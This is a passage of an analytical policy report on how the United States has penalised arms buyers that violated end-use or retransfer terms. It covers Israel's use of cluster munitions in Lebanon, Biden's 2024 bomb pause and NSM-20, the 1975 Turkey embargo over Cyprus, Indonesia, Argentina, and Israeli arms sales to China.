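In mid-July the administration sent Congress a classified letter saying, in effect, that there were grounds to believe Israel had violated its agreements. The Congressional Research Service dates the decision to July 15, and the Jewish Telegraphic Agency dates the letter to July 16. On July 19 the White House halted shipments of cluster shells and related materials while it studied Israel's reply.

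The following week, after a second classified letter to Congress, Reagan made the suspension indefinite. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that State Department spokesman Dean Fischer repeatedly called this a policy decision, not a legal determination that Israel had violated its agreements. Fischer also denied that Reagan meant to push Israel back into a ceasefire, although Israeli forces had been bombarding west Beirut for six days.

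A formal determination would have cut off Israel's American credits and loan guarantees, with no waiver available under section 3. By calling the suspension a policy decision, Reagan could stop one weapon without cutting off the financing.

Sources differ on how much ammunition the United States held back. The administration first cited 1,400 rounds, while The Christian Science Monitor reported 4,000 artillery shells. The numbers may refer to different shipments, because Fischer would not say whether the 155 mm shells he announced were part of the ammunition halted a week earlier.

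Either amount was small, and Israel could do without it because it had large stocks of cluster weapons and made its own, which were free of American conditions. In July the White House said that its order did not affect other military shipments. By October the United States was also holding up 75 F-16s, which were worth far more. The Monitor listed extending that hold as one possible response if officials confirmed Lamb's findings, but it did not say that cluster munitions were the original reason for the hold.

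Officials never published a conclusion. In October a State Department official said the United States was "watching" the situation and that findings were unlikely soon, if at all. Reagan lifted the ban in November 1988, in the last months of his presidency. In the Los Angeles Times' *Bomb Sales to Israel OKd*, an American embassy spokesman explained that Israel had given assurances that it would not use the weapons against civilians. He added that there was no reason to keep the embargo if selling the bombs would increase Israel's security, an argument that would have applied equally in 1982.

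This suspension can fairly be called a punishment. Reagan imposed it because of how Israel had used the weapons, kept it for six years and required a promise before ending it. Israel lost access to the weapon despite the lack of a formal determination, but the punishment was light because Israel could replace what it lost.

### Cluster munitions again in 2006

Israel's next large campaign in Lebanon is a rough test of whether the suspension changed its behavior. In July and August 2006, Israel fought Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese militia, for about a month. Human Rights Watch reported in January 2007 that demining groups estimated Israel had used cluster munitions containing 2.6 to 4 million bomblets, most of them made in the United States. No country had used cluster munitions so extensively since the 1991 Gulf War.

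About 90% of the cluster attacks came in the last 72 hours of fighting, according to a UN estimate in the Arms Control Association's *Cluster Munitions Under New Scrutiny*. By mid-September UN teams had found 482 sites, including some in residential areas. In August 2006 UN staff found 559 unexploded M-42 bomblets, which look like flashlight batteries, in southern Lebanon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Investigates Israel’s Use of Cluster Bombs*. Lamb had described the same type of bomblet in 1982.

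Israel's arguments were also familiar. It accused Hezbollah of deliberately keeping its weapons among civilians and said that no rule prohibited cluster munitions, which American forces had used in Afghanistan and Iraq. An embassy spokesman added that not all of Israel's cluster bombs were American or subject to American restrictions. These are reasonable answers to the charge that cluster munitions are always unlawful, but not to the charge that Israel broke a specific promise about the American ones. That promise reportedly still limited Israel to using them only against organized armies and clearly identified military targets. Human Rights Watch found that many of the attacks had no evident military objective, and cited testimony from Israeli soldiers.

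The State Department's compliance office opened an inquiry in August. In January 2007 it reached a preliminary finding that Israel had violated its agreements, and the Bush administration was due to report this finding to Congress. Human Rights Watch called for an immediate end to cluster sales to Israel. There is no sign that the administration stopped the sales or otherwise penalized Israel because of the finding, though it had stronger official grounds for a suspension than Reagan had claimed for his in 1982.

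The 2006 campaign is strong evidence that the earlier suspension had no lasting effect on how Israel used cluster munitions, but weaker evidence that suspensions can't work. Eighteen years had passed since the ban ended, and different people were in charge. The United States had also resumed supplies, so Israel could have concluded that at worst it would temporarily lose access to new shells. Most of the bomblets used in 2006 were American-made, which suggests that a permanent ban might at least have limited the scale of the bombardment.

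Congress eventually restricted exports of cluster munitions to all buyers. In September 2006 the Senate voted 70 to 30 against an amendment that would have limited both transfers and the American military's own use of the weapons. A law of December 2007 restricted only exports and lasted one year. President Obama signed a permanent version on March 11, 2009. According to Human Rights Watch, it allows exports only if less than 1% of the bomblets fail to explode and the buyer agrees not to use them where civilians are known to be present. Human Rights Watch's estimate of about 1 million unexploded bomblets in Lebanon implies a failure rate there of 25% to 38%.

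Few American cluster munitions met the 1% standard, so the law ended nearly all exports. Israel and at least seven other buyers in the region lost access to them. This was a material loss for Israel, whose use of the weapons in Lebanon had helped create pressure for the law. But it was not a penalty for breaking an agreement, since buyers that had kept their promises lost access too.

### The 2,000-pound bombs

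In early May 2024, during the war that followed Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, President Biden paused a shipment to Israel of 1,800 bombs weighing 2,000 pounds and 1,700 weighing 500 pounds. Israel was preparing to attack Rafah, a city in southern Gaza where more than a million civilians were sheltering. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told senators that a small precision bomb was useful in such a place, "but maybe not so much a 2,000-pound bomb".

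Biden was trying to influence an operation that had hardly begun. At the same hearing, Senator Shelley Moore Capito asked Austin whether the United States was withholding weapons because of Israel's strategy in Rafah, and he said yes, as quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Biden Emboldens Hamas With His Latest Israel Arms Shutdown*. Biden also threatened to withhold artillery shells and other weapons if Israel entered the city's population centers, but said it had "not yet" crossed his red lines, according to Fortune (2024). Unlike the suspension of 1982, the pause was not a punishment for a violation, since the administration did not say that Israel had broken its end-use terms with the bombs it already had.

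Almost all other shipments continued. Congress had approved more than $14 billion in military aid for Israel the month before, and within a week of Austin's testimony the administration was reportedly moving ahead with $1 billion in new arms.

The pause did not keep Israel out of Rafah. American officials said the early operations there were limited, which might mean that Biden's pressure had some effect, but they also had an interest in not saying that Israel had ignored the President. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the pause as much more of a political symbol than a military problem. Biden held back only one shipment but suffered much of the political damage that a cutoff would have caused. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu used the pause to rally Republicans against him and falsely claimed that there was an arms embargo, while Biden's progressive critics were hardly less critical than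 before.

Israel also benefited from the change of president. Its ambassador in Washington predicted in January 2025 that Donald Trump would release the bombs early in his term. Within a week of taking office, Trump released the 1,800 large bombs that Biden had held back, and they left American storage for Israel. He stressed that Israel had already paid for them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later told Netanyahu that the munitions were useful against "radical enemies", according to the U.S. Air Force's *U.S., DOD's Commitment to Israel Includes Munitions Previously Withheld*.

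### The 2024 report on Israel's assurances

While the bombs were on hold, the Biden administration had to tell Congress whether Israel was using American weapons lawfully. It had imposed this requirement on itself in February 2024 with National Security Memorandum 20 (NSM-20), after Senator Chris Van Hollen proposed similar conditions in an aid bill.

Under the memorandum, governments that received American-funded weapons had to promise in writing to obey international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war, and not to arbitrarily obstruct American-backed aid. This partly filled a gap in the AECA and the standard sales letter. The memorandum exempted air defense systems and did not cover weapons that countries bought with their own money.

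If the Secretary of State or Defense doubted an assurance, the Secretary had 45 days to report to the President with next steps, from asking for a fresh assurance to suspending transfers. *President Biden Issues Memorandum Requiring Assurances from Recipients of U.S. Military Aid* (2024), an article in the American Journal of International Law, explains that the memorandum did not make suspension automatic when a country broke an assurance.

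Israel gave its assurances in March, and the administration reported on May 10. The State Department's *Report to Congress under Section 2 of the National Security Memorandum* (2024) found it "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with its obligations under humanitarian law "or with established best practices" for protecting civilians. The "or" makes the finding much weaker, because it would be true even if Israel had only fallen short of best practice, which is not in itself illegal. The department's *NSM 20 Report to Congress Key Findings* judged the assurances of Israel and six other governments credible and reliable, so supplies could continue.

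The officials had several reasons for not going further. The United States had no personnel on the ground in Gaza, and Hamas fought from among and beneath civilians, so it was often hard to establish a strike's intended target. Israeli military lawyers give binding advice during operations, and Israel had opened criminal investigations. After killing seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, it admitted a "grave mistake" and dismissed officers. The department argued that individual violations do not necessarily disprove a country's commitment to the law if it investigates them properly. American intelligence agencies had no direct indication that Israel was deliberately targeting civilians, though they judged that it could do more to avoid harming them.

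Supporters of Israel, including the American Jewish Committee, emphasized that the department had not identified any specific violation. Ben Cardin, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said he agreed with the assessment that Israel had not violated humanitarian law, but the department had not said that. It had said it could not reach conclusions about individual strikes.

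Critics thought the department had avoided the question. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Biden Administration's NSM-20 Finding on Israel* (2024) criticized the finding as too vague to trigger any penalty. Van Hollen said officials had disregarded their own experts' views. According to Just Security's *Key Takeaways from Biden Administration Report on Israeli Use of US Weapons*, the State Department's human rights bureau and the US Agency for International Development had reportedly recommended finding that Israel had violated the memorandum's terms. Stacy Gilbert, a State Department adviser, resigned over the report. She said the department's humanitarian experts believed Israel was blocking aid. The report denied that Israel was doing so in the sense that would have made further military assistance illegal.

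The administration could have questioned Israel's assurances without ruling on any individual strike. Defenders of the report are right that an outsider usually can't judge whether an attack was lawful without knowing what the commander knew about the target. But Israel had not given the administration complete information on whether American weapons were involved in the disputed incidents, and officials knew of no Israeli prosecution for civilian harm since the war began. They had also received 85 allegations through their process for civilian harm and closed only about 40% of them. The memorandum offered a mild remedy, a request for new assurances backed by better information. By calling the existing assurances reliable, the department gave up that leverage. Israel, like the UAE when it was slow to answer questions about its armored vehicles, suffered no penalty for giving investigators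 too little information.

### Reversal in 2025 and new sales in 2026

National Security Adviser Michael Waltz issued an order cancelling the memorandum on February 21, 2025, according to *Trump rescinds Biden policy meant to block U.S. arms* (Marcus). The second annual report would have been due that spring. Republican critics had argued the year before that the memorandum duplicated existing law and invited inconsistent interpretations. Van Hollen called the cancellation "shameful", The Jerusalem Post reported. In March, Trump also withdrew Biden's general policy on arms transfers and did not replace it, according to *Trump Rescinds Biden’s Arms Transfers Policy* (Shetty, 2025). That policy had aimed to prevent sales that risked contributing to violations of humanitarian law.

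Sales grew quickly afterwards. In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio bypassed the normal congressional review to approve a sale of nearly $3 billion to Israel, and in January 2026 the administration approved another $6.67 billion, according to ABC News' *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs* (2026).

On September 15, 2026, the Trump administration informally told congressional committees of a planned $2.8 billion package. It included 20,000 MK-84s, the type Biden had held back, and 20,000 BLU-117s, according to Pamuk (2026), *Trump administration plans $2.8 billion munitions sale to Israel, sources say*. The total of 40,000 is about 22 times the number of 2,000-pound bombs in the paused shipment.

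Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, refused to clear the sale. He said the administration had not given sufficient assurances that Israel would use the bombs in accordance with American law and with protections for civilians in Gaza and Lebanon (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks Places Hold on Trump Administration’s $2.8 Billion Bomb Sale to Israel*, 2026). Jeanne Shaheen, his counterpart in the Senate, also placed a hold (Scott, *Senate Democrat Jeanne Shaheen Joins Gregory Meeks*, 2026). Rubio could override both holds by declaring an emergency, as he had before.

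The dispute over Israel's treatment now extends to the Leahy laws on aid to abusive military units. *Inspector General Report Shows State Department's Unlawful "Israel Exception"* (Blaha, November 2026) argues that a new inspector general's report shows the State Department failing to apply them to Israel. Israel gets much of its American equipment through aid, so strict enforcement could affect it far more than a cash buyer such as the UAE.

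## Cutting off a country's arms: Turkey after Cyprus, with Indonesia and Argentina

The United States withheld only particular weapons from Israel, and only temporarily, but in February 1975 it stopped nearly all arms supplies to Turkey, a NATO ally that had invaded Cyprus with American equipment. This is the most severe American response on record to a breach of end-use terms. Congress forced the embargo on President Gerald Ford, who had vetoed two earlier versions. The embargo was in full force for eight months and partly in force for almost three more years. Turkey responded by shutting American sites that monitored Soviet missile tests, and its troops stayed on Cyprus.

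Indonesia in 1975 and Argentina in 1982 also used American weapons in invasions, but the United States withheld much less from them than from Turkey. In both cases the executive branch decided what to withhold and for how long.

### The promise of 1947 and the invasion of 1974

In 1947, when American military aid to Turkey began, Turkey agreed to get American consent before using the aid for any purpose other than the one for which the United States had supplied it. By 1973 the United States furnished 90% of Turkey's military equipment, according to *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, an official U.S. Department of Defense history that draws on declassified files. Almost any war Turkey fought would therefore raise the question of whether it was complying with the agreement.

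Cyprus lies less than 50 miles off the Turkish coast. In 1974 about 80% of its people were Greek and less than 20% Turkish. On July 15 the military junta that ruled Greece organized a coup on the island and installed a president who wanted union with Greece. Turkey invaded on July 20. A cease-fire began on July 22, and within two days both the new president and the junta had fallen. On August 14 Turkey attacked again, and it soon held about 40% of the island. It then expelled some 200,000 Greek Cypriots from that territory.

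Turkey had a respectable argument for its first attack. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey the right to intervene if one of them decided that Cyprus's constitution was under threat, and the coup plainly threatened it. The argument was much weaker for the second attack, in August, when the coup had already collapsed and Turkey took areas where few Turks lived. Neither attack protected Turkey's own territory, so both were self-defense only in a loose sense.

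### Ford against Congress

Congress had written the first penalties for misuse into the arms sales law the year before the invasion. The American Hellenic Institute, a Greek American advocacy group, argues that the invasion made Turkey "immediately ineligible" for military aid and sales, and that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger should have declared it so. Turkey was ineligible only if its violation was substantial, and the President and Congress disagreed about whether it was, according to the Congressional Research Service.

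The executive branch suspended new credits, loan guarantees and major cash sales to Turkey from late July until October 17, though it let Turkey keep buying spare parts. Declassified minutes show that Kissinger did not want this to look like a penalty. On August 14, as the second offensive began, he learned of a message ordering two ships with cargo for Greece and Turkey to stop. He called it "total nonsense" and told officials to "keep going as if nothing is happening". He also had them delay aircraft deliveries by several days and blame technical problems, an excuse that, if believed, would keep the buyer from connecting the delay to its end-use terms.

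Ford thought Congress was ignoring the facts that the Greek Cypriots had also used American weapons and that the junta had caused the crisis. He also feared for American bases and listening posts in Turkey. In his October 1974 *Statement on House Action To Suspend United States Military Assistance to Turkey*, he added that a deadlock would hurt the Greeks most, because they had the most to gain from a compromise.

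Members of Congress had several motives besides enforcing the law. After the junta fell, many wanted to support the new Greek democracy. Some also faced electoral pressure, since about 1.25 million Greek Americans lived in the United States, compared with an estimated 54,000 ethnic Turks. This doesn't explain every member's position. One told Ford that he had 450 Greek voters and did not need the issue politically, according to a declassified record at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Watergate had also left Congress eager to restrain the executive. Turkey had annoyed Washington two weeks before the coup by ending its ban on growing opium poppies, and officials were already discussing whether to threaten its military aid.

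On September 24, 1974, the House voted 307 to 90 to stop funds for military aid to Turkey until President Ford could certify a satisfactory agreement about the forces on Cyprus. In October, Ford vetoed two bills containing a cutoff. A White House list of the votes in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Turkey* file shows that the House fell 16 votes short of overriding the first veto and two short on the second, though the Pentagon's history says that it overrode both.

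The two sides then compromised. On October 17 Ford signed an embargo that he could waive until December 10. He used the waiver, and when it expired, the embargo took effect for about three weeks. A new aid law at the end of December made the embargo permanent but let Ford waive it again until February 5, 1975. The waivers gave him time to show progress on Cyprus, but he couldn't show enough. In mid-January the Pentagon notified Congress of a $230 million offer to upgrade Turkey's tanks, which members saw as an attempt to rush aid through before the deadline.

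In *Statement on Suspension of United States Military Assistance to Turkey*, Ford (1975) promised on February 5 to comply fully with the law but said the suspension would probably make a settlement harder. Turkey therefore knew from the first day that the President wanted the embargo lifted.

### What the embargo stopped

The embargo applied even to goods Turkey had already paid for. According to the White House file, two American ships bound for Turkey returned their military cargo to the United States, and a third did not load. The State Department suspended export licenses for goods still in American ports, and training visits in both directions stopped. A Turkish ship that had sailed two days earlier with vehicles, ammunition and weapons was beyond American control.

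By October 1975 the United States was withholding $185 million of equipment, including 24 F-4E fighters. Turkey was paying installments, interest and storage fees on the jets, as Pakistan later did on its undelivered F-16s. Soon after the cutoff, defense officials told Congress that they expected Turkey's air force to stop being effective in about six months and its navy to deteriorate badly in nine, while the army could keep units operating for up to a year. Some supporters of the embargo welcomed the forecast. Senator Thomas Eagleton hoped that the effects would be severe enough to make Turkey offer concessions.

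Turkey still had other ways to get American-designed weapons. Italy built F-104S fighters under license from Lockheed and wanted to sell some to Turkey. The State Department approved the transfer of 18 on October 11, 1974, while Congress was voting on the cutoff. It gave final approval for 18 more on February 5, 1975, the day the embargo began.

GAO (1975) examined the transfers at the request of a House committee chairman and concluded that they were legal, though perhaps not within the spirit of the embargo. The United States could not approve transfers to countries it would not supply itself, but this ban covered only weapons the US government had sold, and the Italian jets came from a commercial license. GAO did not know whether Turkey had bought the second 18.

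Britain did not join the embargo either. In November 1974 a minister told Parliament that the government judged each arms sale to Turkey separately, weighing the situation in Cyprus against Turkey's NATO membership (Hansard, *Turkey Arms Supplies*).

Turkey also began to make more of its own equipment. The military electronics company Aselsan, now one of its largest arms makers, was founded in 1975. The embargo gave Turkey a strong reason to build such an industry, but probably not the only one. During the invasion, Turkish forces had accidentally attacked and sunk their own ships, which was itself a reason to want better military radios.

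### What Turkey closed

In mid-June 1975 Turkey gave the United States 30 days to resume aid or discuss reducing American facilities on Turkish soil. The Senate had already voted, 41 to 40, to resume most military aid. On July 24 the House rejected a milder bill, 223 to 206.

The next day Turkey's Council of Ministers declared that the 1969 defense cooperation agreement was no longer valid. It halted activities at all joint installations, except for NATO work at Incirlik air base, and put the installations under Turkish military control. American operations stopped at four major intelligence sites and a radio navigation facility.

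A week later Ford offered Turkey $50 million in emergency military assistance, and Kissinger said that Turkey had turned it down. Turkish officials denied that anyone had mentioned an amount, according to a Washington Post report held in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Turkey had good reason to refuse in any case. According to White House papers, Ford's emergency power covered only grants, and he could not use it to release the goods Turkey had bought or to let other NATO countries supply American equipment.

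The United States lost more intelligence from the closures than the Pentagon had expected. In August 1976 a senior defense official, Eugene McAuliffe, told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that over 80% of the information from sites in Turkey was gone. This reduced total US intelligence on Soviet missile tests by 15% and on Soviet forces in and around the Black Sea by half. McAuliffe wanted the sites back, but he gave these figures privately to his superior, so they are better evidence than the administration's public warnings.

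Some senators thought the sites mattered less. At a Senate Committee on Foreign Relations hearing in September 1976, published as *United States-Turkish Defense Cooperation Agreement* (1977), Claiborne Pell said they only added "a measure of confidence" to American intelligence. Under Secretary of State Philip Habib said other sites could not replace most of the lost information, and that the loss was growing worse.

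### How the embargo ended

On October 2, 1975, the House reversed itself and voted 237 to 176 to ease the arms embargo on Turkey. Members who had switched sides said the embargo had failed to bring a settlement on Cyprus, according to *House lifts arms ban on Turkey*, a news report in Papers Past.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-104* (1975), which Ford signed four days later, allowed Turkey to receive everything it had contracted for by February 5 and to buy from American companies again. Turkey could also get government sales and credits once Congress had passed the next aid law, but only for equipment that the President certified it needed for its NATO duties. The law did not restore grants. Turkey kept these benefits only while it observed the cease-fire, sent no more American weapons to Cyprus and did not increase its forces there. Congress had at first demanded an agreement about the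 occupying forces, but now asked only that Turkey not add to them.

The American sites stayed closed. In March 1976 Kissinger signed an agreement to reopen them that would have given Turkey $1 billion over four years, with $200 million in grants and the rest in loan guarantees. This was generous for a country under a partial embargo. Two months before the invasion, the Pentagon had planned $875 million in aid and credits over five years, so the new agreement would have raised the yearly average from $175 million to $250 million.

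Greece wanted a similar deal, and Kissinger set a ceiling of $700 million for it. Pell objected to paying what amounted to rent for bases that defended Turkey and called the plan "pure Alice in Wonderland". Congress adjourned without approving the agreement, but it had already authorized $156 million in military sales and grants to Turkey for fiscal year 1976 and $175 million for 1977.

President Jimmy Carter ended the embargo on September 26, 1978, under a law he signed that day. To do so, he had to certify that full military cooperation with Turkey was in American and NATO interests. According to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 880*, the bill also required him to certify that Turkey was acting in good faith toward a settlement, the return of refugees and the "continued removal" of its troops. A President can certify good faith far more easily than a withdrawal. The U.S. Code still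 commits the United States to seeking the departure of Turkish forces from Cyprus.

### Whether the embargo was worth its cost

The embargo failed to get Turkey to leave Cyprus or make the concessions that Congress wanted. The White House argued in 1975 that it had made matters worse. In January and early February, before the embargo began, Turkey had offered to reopen Nicosia's airport, share Famagusta's harbor and let several thousand refugees go home. Once the embargo was in force, the Turkish government said it could not be accommodating under pressure. But the Greek Cypriots had rejected those offers and broken off the talks, so the embargo was not the only obstacle.

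Supporters of the embargo replied that the administration had undercut it. The White House denied this, pointing out that it had halted new shipments in the fall of 1974 and kept urging Turkey to compromise. The embargo's supporters were at least partly right, because the administration approved the Italian jets and openly worked for repeal, which gave Turkey reason to hold out. A longer embargo with the President's support might have achieved more, but Turkey would still have had to give up territory it had fought for, which is much harder to obtain than the return of a few tanks from Iraq.

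Pentagon officials and outside advisers had disagreed beforehand about how Turkey would react. Cyrus Vance, a former deputy defense secretary who was advising the Democrats, thought tough bargaining would work. Harry Bergold, the Pentagon official responsible for NATO affairs, correctly predicted that it would not. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger concluded that Turkey had learned from the affair that it had "blackmail power" over American facilities. Vance was Carter's Secretary of State when Carter ended the embargo three years later.

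The embargo may still have deterred other governments. In a July 1975 paper, the White House called it an "uncontrovertible warning" to every country with American arms. But the White House was trying to persuade Congress that the embargo had done enough, and later events give the claim little support. Indonesia invaded East Timor that December, and Israel invaded Lebanon in March 1978, while the partial embargo on Turkey was still in force. But the embargo could have deterred some governments without anyone knowing, because a decision not to misuse weapons would leave no trace.

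A better argument for the embargo is that it upheld the law. The executive would not apply the new penalties to Turkey, so if Congress had done nothing, the penalties would have gone unenforced in the first major case. The embargo also punished Turkey, although Congress mainly used it to put pressure on Turkey over Cyprus.

The embargo also affected later arms sales. The standard sales letter includes a Cyprus clause, based on a rule in the U.S. Code that covers agreements made after December 22, 1987.

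### Indonesia and East Timor, 1975 to 1976

On December 7, 1975, Indonesia invaded East Timor, a Portuguese colony that was becoming independent. Ford and Kissinger had met President Suharto in Jakarta the day before. According to the declassified American record, Ford told Suharto that the United States would understand and would not press him. Kissinger warned that the use of American-made arms could create problems.

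Afterwards the administration announced no penalty but began what it called a policy review, because Indonesia's use of American equipment might conflict with the law and with its agreements. During the review it issued no new sales contracts or aid orders but kept delivering equipment that Indonesia had already ordered, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The review ended in late May 1976, and aid and sales resumed in July, the month in which Indonesia annexed East Timor. Neither the administration nor Congress made even a tentative finding about a violation. Since weapons often take years to arrive, holding up new orders for about seven months probably made no difference to the Indonesian army in East Timor.

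### Argentina and the Falklands, 1982

Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain on April 2, 1982. On April 30 the Reagan administration told Congress that Argentina "may" have substantially violated its agreements by using American equipment in the occupation. The administration suspended all deliveries under commitments made before October 1, 1978.

The suspension covered existing orders, so on paper it was tougher than the hold on Indonesia. But those orders were all more than three and a half years old, and other restrictions on military aid to Argentina were already in place. The administration was withholding what remained of old commitments from a country that had attacked one of its closest allies. British forces retook the islands in June, and Reagan lifted the suspension on September 24 without ever determining that Argentina had broken the terms of its arms purchases.

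### How the three cutoffs compare

| | Turkey | Indonesia | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed it | Congress, against the President's wishes | The Ford administration | The Reagan administration |
| What could still arrive | At first almost nothing; from October 1975, existing orders, commercial purchases and some NATO equipment | Everything already on order | Little, because of older restrictions |
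| How long it lasted | 44 months, 8 of them in full | About 7 months | Almost 5 months |
| The invaded territory when it ended | Still under Turkish occupation | Annexed by Indonesia | Back under British control |

The embargo on Turkey lasted longest partly because the President could not end it alone. Each step to ease it needed a vote in Congress, where many members had publicly committed themselves to a result on Cyprus. With Indonesia and Argentina, only the administration had to change its mind. Congress is therefore the greater risk to a buyer, though it rarely acts this way. It took an invasion, a weakened presidency and a large group of interested voters to produce the embargo on Turkey, and even then Ford won two delays.

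How much each cutoff hurt depended largely on how the United States treated existing orders. Turkey lost jets it was already paying for and spare parts its forces needed within months, whereas Indonesia lost only the chance to sign new contracts for a while.

None of the three governments regained its arms supplies by giving up the territory it had taken. Argentina left the islands only because Britain defeated it. Congress eased the embargo on Turkey because it was not working and because the United States was losing intelligence every month the listening posts stayed closed. The Ford administration had wanted good relations with Indonesia from the start, so Indonesia did not have to threaten anything.

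## Withholding joint projects and demanding new laws: Israeli arms sales to China

In April 2005 the United States stopped sharing some information with Israel about the F-35, a fighter jet it was developing with allies, because Israel was working on attack drones it had sold to China. The suspension lasted about seven months. By the end of 2007 Israel had cut its defense ties with China, replaced senior officials and passed a new export control law.

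In these disputes, Washington feared that military technology would strengthen a rival, which is also the main worry about exported AI chips. But the United States responded most firmly over weapons that Israel had designed itself, and did much less where a retransfer term most clearly applied.

### Israeli exports and American technology

Israel began secretly selling arms to China in 1979. By 2000 the two countries had made more than 60 defense deals, worth $1 billion to $2 billion by conservative estimates (Evron 2013, *Between Beijing and Washington*). Israel's armed forces are too small a market to support its arms industry, which earns more than 70% of its income abroad.

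Retransfer terms plainly cover American weapons, components and technical data, but copies are a harder case. In *Israel's Unauthorized Arms Transfers*, Duncan Clarke (1995) describes American officials' complaint that Israeli engineers took apart American products, copied the designs with some changes and sold the results as Israeli. The officials held that the AECA still covered such products. Israel usually replied that it had changed any American technology so thoroughly that the product was its own.

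The United States and Israel argued for years about the Python-3, an air-to-air missile that Israel sold to China. American officials said Israel had adapted it from the American Sidewinder. Israel claimed to have an export version without American components, but that would not settle the dispute if the design itself was American. China made its own version and apparently sold it to Iraq.

### The Patriot allegations of 1992

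The clearest retransfer term covered the Patriot, an American air defense missile. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States gave Israel two Patriot batteries on condition that it not share the technology with other countries, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, March 11, 1992*. A year later, the press reported American intelligence that Israel might have passed the technology to China. China could have used it to modify its ballistic missiles so they would evade American defenses.

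Defense Secretary Dick Cheney showed the intelligence to Israel's defense minister, Moshe Arens, on March 16. Arens denied the charge and agreed to an inspection. A 17-member American team went to Israel and found every missile intact, but it could not tell whether Israel had given China photographs or other information, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Thursday, April 2, 1992*. JTA, the Jewish news agency, reported that the State Department nevertheless gave Israel "a clean bill of health".

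The inspection was good evidence that Israel had not shipped a missile to China, but very weak evidence that it had kept the technology secret. Clarke reports that the Pentagon did not join in clearing Israel, that Cheney concluded Israel was guilty, and that many officials believed Israel had handed over technical documents. In January 1993 the departing CIA director, Robert Gates, said that China had obtained Patriot technology but that officials disagreed about whether it came from Israel. The United States officially cleared Israel, but the case remains a suspected violation.

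### The inspector general's report

On April 1, 1992, the day before the clearance, the State Department's inspector general, Sherman Funk, released a broader and more damaging report that did not deal with the Patriot. Funk found that intelligence since about 1983 showed a "systematic and growing pattern of unauthorized transfers" by a major recipient of American arms. Only the classified version identified the recipient as Israel.

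Funk mainly criticized the State Department's own arms sales bureau, which he accused of ignoring scores of intelligence reports and failing to tell Congress about them even though the law required it. His staff found that the bureau had carried out only three or four end-use checks on thousands of commercial sales to Israel. IRmep's *Report of Audit*, the advocacy group's account of a declassified annex, adds that one check found American telemetry equipment being used for a prohibited purpose, and that the State Department closed the case without acting.

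The evidence against Israel was largely secret, and not everyone who saw it was convinced. The bureau replied that a claim is not true just because it appears in an intelligence publication. According to *Israeli Arms Transfers*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, a review by several agencies found that "almost all" the reports of violations "were not credible". A congressional source told JTA that the unauthorized items seemed to be things like "screws, nuts and bolts". Arens flatly denied that Israel had diverted American technology into its exports but publicly confirmed that it sold some arms to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Pressing Israel on Arms-Transfer Reports* (1992).

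Clarke's interviews with officials support Funk. One official said that a secret Israeli inquiry had confirmed the report's essential findings. Former officials also said that Israel and a Dutch company had each sold China American thermal sights for tanks without permission. China sold some of the tanks fitted with these sights to Iraq, which used them against US Marines in 1991, and the United States then obtained physical evidence of the transfer. Most of these sources were anonymous, but because of the physical evidence, the claim about the sights could not have been only an analyst's guess.

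Funk recommended that the State Department calculate the value of the unauthorized transfers and recover the money where it legally could. He also wanted it to license exports to Israel only if it could thoroughly check their end use. There is no sign that the department recovered anything. It tightened its procedures, opened regular talks with Israel about technology and, from 1992, withheld export licenses for Python-3 components, a material but narrow penalty. The head of the arms sales bureau received a mild reprimand, and under President Clinton the flow of American technology to Israel rose sharply.

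In January 1995 the State Department was investigating whether Israel had passed American technology from the Lavi to China for a new fighter. Israel had developed the Lavi, a fighter based on the F-16, with American money before cancelling it in 1987. A spokesman promised sanctions if the department found evidence of an illegal transfer but said it had found none so far, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington Investigates Reports Israel Helped China Develop Jet* (1995). Ten years later Pentagon officials were still telling reporters that much of the Lavi's design appeared to be in the Chinese jet. No sanctions are known to have followed.

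### The Phalcon sale

In 1996 Israel agreed to install the Phalcon, an airborne early-warning radar, on four Russian-supplied aircraft for China in a deal worth about $1 billion. The deal would have given China its first aircraft able to track many distant planes and ships at once, and the Pentagon feared this would help China in a war over Taiwan.

No American end-use or retransfer term covered the radar. State Department spokesman James Rubin said in November 1999 that the United States had "no reason to believe" it contained American-controlled technology, so American law could not prohibit the sale (Arms Control Association, *Mixed U.S. Signals on Israel-China Deal*). Washington had to rely on persuading Israel and threatening to withdraw its support.

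Defense Secretary William Cohen publicly objected to Israel's planned Phalcon sale to China in April 2000, standing beside Prime Minister Ehud Barak. Barak answered that Israel understood American concerns but had contracts to honor. Boese (2000) reports in *Israel Rebuffs U.S. Demand To Cancel China Arms Deal* that Sonny Callahan, who chaired the House subcommittee on foreign aid, threatened to withhold $250 million in aid, the price of one Phalcon. The State Department opposed linking the sale to aid.

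That July, Barak canceled the sale while at Camp David for American-led peace talks with the Palestinians. Evron attributes the decision both to implicit threats against military aid and to Barak's need for American support in the talks. Barak at first left open the possibility of reviving the sale, but his successor, Ariel Sharon, told China in July 2001 that Israel would not reconsider. Israel later agreed to pay China $350 million in compensation. China had asked for $1.2 billion, Israel National News reported.

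Israel had reasons to feel badly treated, since it had told Washington about the sale in 1996 and said it had received approval. American officials said they had objected privately from the start. The Arms Control Association's *Israel Cancels Radar Deal With China* (2001) reports that an Israeli spokesman called American opposition a "mistake" because China would buy a similar system elsewhere or develop one. The United States later let Israel sell the Phalcon to India for $1.1 billion, so it had objected to the buyer rather than to exporting the radar.

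The United States pressed Israel to give up a sale that broke no American rule. As a result, Israel lost a valuable contract and had to compensate its customer.

### The Harpy dispute

The Harpy is an Israeli drone that searches for radars and destroys them by crashing into them. Israel sold Harpies to China in the 1990s, with estimates of the number ranging from "a few tens" to 100. In 2004 China sent some back to Israel to be worked on.

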